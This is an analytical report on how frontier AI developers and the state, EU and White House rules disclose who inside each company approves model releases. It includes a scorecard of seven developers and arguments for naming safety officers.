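Completed terms at the AI developers have a median length of 8.5 months. The four current holders have served 5, 8, 26 and 27 months so far, a median of 17, which is twice as long. Comparing the 8.5-month median with a survey of serving bank officers would make the AI developers look less stable than they are, even if people in both industries stayed equally long.

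Heidecke had led safety systems for about 20 months when he left OpenAI, but he had been at the company for about five years. He joined in 2021, according to the LinkedIn profile that Chen cites.

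## What developers must and do disclose about who decides

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI safety requires a developer to tell the public who decides whether a model is safe. California, New York and Illinois each require a description of "internal governance practices", which a company can write without naming an office or a person. The European Union's code of practice calls for more detail on who is responsible for what, but companies give most of that detail to a regulator. Companies vary widely in what they choose to disclose. On five questions about each company's decision-makers, Anthropic scores 3½ out of 5, while Amazon and xAI score half a point each.

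### What the laws require

| Rule | An office? | A named person? | Notice of a change? | A statement of conflicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | Only of material changes to the framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | Only contacts for the regulator | Of material changes to the framework or the company's filing | No |
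| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 1 January 2027 | No, but auditors must assess the senior staff responsible | Only contacts for the state | Of material changes to the framework or the company's filing | Only from the auditors |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes, in outline | No | Updated frameworks go to the regulator | No, but it favours a separate risk executive |
| White House accord, voluntary | Yes, a board committee | No | No | No, though the committee must be "independent" |

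California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, applies in full to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and reviewing risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The law doesn't require them to say who makes that decision. A sentence saying that senior leaders review the results before each launch would probably satisfy the second requirement.

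New York's legislators replaced much of their own text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But they kept a slightly stricter opening in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten matters.

From 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, each large developer must also have a disclosure statement on file with New York's regulator that names three contacts. The first contact is responsible for answering questions from government. This is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to name who decides, but that contact could be a compliance lawyer who has not seen any test results.

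Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The filing must contain all the information that office requires, so the office could probably, without a new law, demand the names of the people who approve releases, though the public might not see them.

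### The Illinois audits

Illinois came third, on 6 July 2026, and is the only one of the three to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed the rules on frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out.

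This is the most promising wording in any of the state laws, because an auditor would have to find out who the responsible people are and whether they have real power. At Amazon, for example, an auditor would have to establish who belongs to the "senior leadership" that makes the launch decision.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the public may learn less than the auditor does, because the developer can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the state has no explicit right to see the full version either.

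Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have. No comparable rule covers the executives who approve a model, even though they may own shares in the developer worth billions of dollars.

Illinois also follows California in requiring an anonymous internal channel for complaints from safety staff, with a summary to officers and directors every quarter, whereas New York has no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois and California laws, companies don't have to share a complaint with an officer it accuses. This could help at Meta, whose framework sends every report to Alexandr Wang, the executive who approves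 releases, but neither law expressly forbids Meta from showing him complaints about himself.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

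Signatories promise to define "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They must assign four jobs: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that all of this works. These jobs are close to the three lines of defence that Jonas Schuett proposed for AI developers, with the board added above them.

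The Code also presumes that a signatory meets the commitment if at least one senior executive does the supporting and monitoring and has no responsibility for core business such as research or product development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's last known Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), would not fit that description because he is also chief science officer. Wang would not fit it either. Anthropic hasn't necessarily broken the commitment, because signatories can meet it in other ways and Anthropic may have given this job to a different executive.

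Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know much more than the public about who decides. The governance passage in Google's April 2026 framework closely follows the Code's wording but does not name any role, which suggests that companies have to make little of this detail public.

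### A change the laws would miss

Suppose a developer's framework gives a safety officer a joint say in every launch, as Anthropic's does, and the chief executive then moves the officer to another job and gives the post to the head of product.

In California the company doesn't have to announce the move, because the post still exists and the framework hasn't changed. The same is true in New York, unless the old officer was one of the three registered contacts. In that case the company would probably have to update its filing, but it wouldn't have to explain the move. In Illinois, the next auditor would have to consider whether the new officer has enough power, and could well object to the second job. The report might be published more than a year after the move, possibly without the passage about the new officer.

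If the company instead abolished a post written into its framework, it would have to rewrite the framework. All three states require developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The laws therefore protect such a post much better than they protect the person in it.

That condition gives developers a reason to describe their safety roles vaguely. All three states can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for later ones. A company that promises to keep a safety officer can break that promise, but Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" is almost impossible to violate. Google removed the names of its councils from its framework on 22 September 2025, a week before California enacted SB 53. There is no evidence that the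 law was the reason, but Google would have had to publish a justification if it had waited until January and the change had counted as material.

It is also unclear which documents the states would enforce. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its legal obligations. If only that framework counts under SB 53, California might have no power to fine Anthropic for failing to fill the RSO post described in the policy. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework.

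### The board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* divides the promises into four layers: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and the board. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, quotes the document at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). According to the quoted text, each company is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors". The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and must ensure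 that the company fixes any problems they find.

Unlike the state laws, the accord calls for an office. But the clause doesn't define "independent", require the company to name the committee's members, or give them the power to stop a launch. A committee could meet its terms by reading reports after each release and asking management for improvements.

The committee on safety and risk described in Anthropic's October prospectus fits the clause well, since neither of its two known members works for the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much stronger powers under the agreements with California and Delaware, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. The accord doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether this committee qualifies. Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have announced a committee under the accord.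 Google and xAI each have a parent company, so it isn't obvious which board is meant for them.

Whether a company signed is a poor indicator of whether it has board oversight. Microsoft didn't sign, but a committee of its board hears regularly from the people who run its responsible AI programme.

The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings concerns who inside a company makes safety decisions.

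### Seven developers on five questions

In the scores below, a yes earns one point, and an answer that covers only some of the people involved or may be out of date earns half a point. Only statements by the company or its controlling foundation, including legal filings, count. A dash means there is no confirmed change of holder to judge the company on.

| Developer | Office named | Holder named | Other posts stated | Changes announced | Conflict rule published | Score | Main documents |
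|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3½ of 5 | Announcement, October 2024; policy, July 2026; prospectus, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 3 of 5 | Committee announcements, 2024; framework, April 2025; Foundation announcement, September 2026 |
| Meta | 1 | ½ | ½ | – | 0 | 2 of 4 | Framework, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1½ of 5 | Post on AGI, April 2025; web page, about March 2026; framework, April 2026 |
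| Microsoft | ½ | ½ | ½ | – | 0 | 1½ of 4 | Framework, February 2026; transparency report, September 2026 |
| Amazon | ½ | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | ½ of 4 | Framework, public by March 2025 |
| xAI | ½ | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | ½ of 4 | Framework, June 2026 |

Anthropic gets a full point for the office because its policy assigns the release decision to the chief executive and the RSO. It gets half a point for the holder because it named Kaplan as RSO in October 2024 but isn't known to have confirmed since then that he still holds the post. It gets half a point for other posts because the announcement gave his research job, but his Johns Hopkins professorship is known from the press. It gets a full point for handovers because it announced its only known one, from Sam McCandlish to Kaplan, when it happened.

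The conflict rule is the hardest to score. Anthropic's prospectus describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as having no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve some risk reports. No such rule applies to Kaplan or Amodei, who have very large shareholdings, so half a point seems fair. Anthropic could raise its total to 4½ by adding one line to its website with the RSO's name, start date and other jobs.

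xAI gets half a point for requiring "risk owners" to reduce particular dangers. It doesn't get the other half because its framework names no office that approves a release. It has never said who the risk owners are, so outsiders can't know what else they do or notice when one is replaced. A risk owner could also be in charge of selling the model, since no published rule prevents it. xAI may well comply with California's law all the same. Its framework mentions risk owners and legal and compliance reviews, and a court could accept these as a description of "internal governance practices".

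Some of the half points are debatable. If answers that may be out of date earned no points, Anthropic would drop to 2½ and Google DeepMind to zero, putting OpenAI first. The order at the bottom wouldn't change much.

The scores also measure openness, which is different from good governance. Meta does fairly well partly because it states plainly that the executive who leads model development also approves releases. Amazon's wording is vaguer. Its process may be more careful than Meta's, but outsiders have no way to tell.

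### How changes became known

Six people's terms in these roles have ended on reasonably certain dates. Companies announced only two of the six changes: McCandlish's handover to Kaplan, and Bret Taylor's replacement as chair of OpenAI's safety committee. The other four people were all at OpenAI. Outsiders learned of Aleksander Mądry's reassignment and the disputed break-up of Dylan Scandinaro's team from the press. They learned of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's move from his LinkedIn post, and of the reorganisation in which Johannes Heidecke left from a staff memo that Wired reported.

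Leaks have mattered at Google too, where the move of Helen King's team became known through an internal email.

Some names became public only because a company answered a reporter's questions. When asked about Candela's departure in April 2025, OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired its Safety Advisory Group. On 18 August 2026, it named Saachi Jain as the executive overseeing its research leaders for cyber, biology and self-improving AI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not previously said who was responsible for this work.

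A reply like this is better than silence but a poor substitute for an announcement. The company words it to answer a particular criticism and may leave out what readers most want to know. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when Jain took over the work, whether she was still interim head of safety, or what had happened to Scandinaro's title. Such replies also depend on somebody asking. Reporters follow OpenAI closely, but few would think to ask Amazon which lawyer receives its safety warnings.

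Staff who work on transparency may also leave without a company announcement. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his own resignation in October, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He didn't hold a designated safety decision role, so his departure isn't a case of failing to disclose a decision-maker, but OpenAI did lose someone who might have argued for disclosing who makes those decisions.

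### What outside assessments measure

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, eight experts graded eight AI developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using published material and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

One of the six areas is governance and accountability, but it mostly covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. A developer could score well in this area without saying who approves its models. The index also left out Microsoft and Amazon, and it came out before Anthropic and Meta rewrote their frameworks and before OpenAI and Google reorganised their safety staff. Experts can reasonably disagree about a letter grade, and companies that answer the survey give them more information.

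SaferAI's risk governance ratings come closer to the question. The nonprofit, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, gave xAI 75% for defining risk owners and 0% for having an executive risk officer. These scores match the half point above quite well. But the ratings are based on what a company has written down, and xAI earned its 75% without identifying any risk owners.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 itself against ten principles, including accountability and governance, on a four-level scale. It finds only partial or vague alignment and calls the law a "foundational but limited" regime. The result depends on the chosen principles, and a four-level scale can't show much detail. Still, the finding fits the text of the law, which requires governance practices without specifying any.

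### Should companies name the holders?

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before publicly naming a safety officer. People who work on dangerous technology attract threats from those who think they are reckless and from those who think they are holding back progress. Blackmailers or foreign intelligence services could also target a named officer, especially one who can approve access to a model's weights.

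Naming one person may also mislead. If eight people advise on a launch and the chief executive decides, publishing the name of the group's chair could lead people to blame the chair for the chief executive's decision. Advisers might also be more willing to recommend an unpopular delay if nobody outside the company knows who they are.

These arguments are strongest for junior staff and weakest for the people who make the final decision. Amodei, Sam Altman, Wang and Microsoft's Brad Smith are already public figures, and confirming their part in a release decision would add little to the risks they face. Kaplan and Zico Kolter are well known too. A company can also publish a name, a start date and a list of other jobs without giving an address or a phone number.

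A company could give the names of less senior people to a regulator in confidence. New York and Illinois already do something similar with their registered contacts, and Illinois keeps the contact details off its public list of developers. The public would still learn that the post existed and was filled, and the regulator would notice if its holder changed every few months or also had a commercial job, such as head of sales.

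Publishing more solves the scapegoat problem better than publishing less. If a company disclosed who advised, who decided and whether the decision followed the advice, nobody would need to blame the chair of an advisory group for an executive's choice. Candid advice is harder to protect, so for an advisory group it may be enough to name the chair and give the number of members.

The Next Web argues that regulators, reporters and a company's own staff can hold a named team to account after the event, but not a group of unnamed senior people. It overstated what OpenAI's Preparedness team had the power to decide, but the argument holds for whoever does have that power. Outsiders can't check decision-makers for conflicts of interest without knowing who they are. Illinois has accepted this reasoning for auditors, whose names must appear in their reports unless the developer can justify removing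 them. The case for naming the executives whose work they check seems at least as strong.
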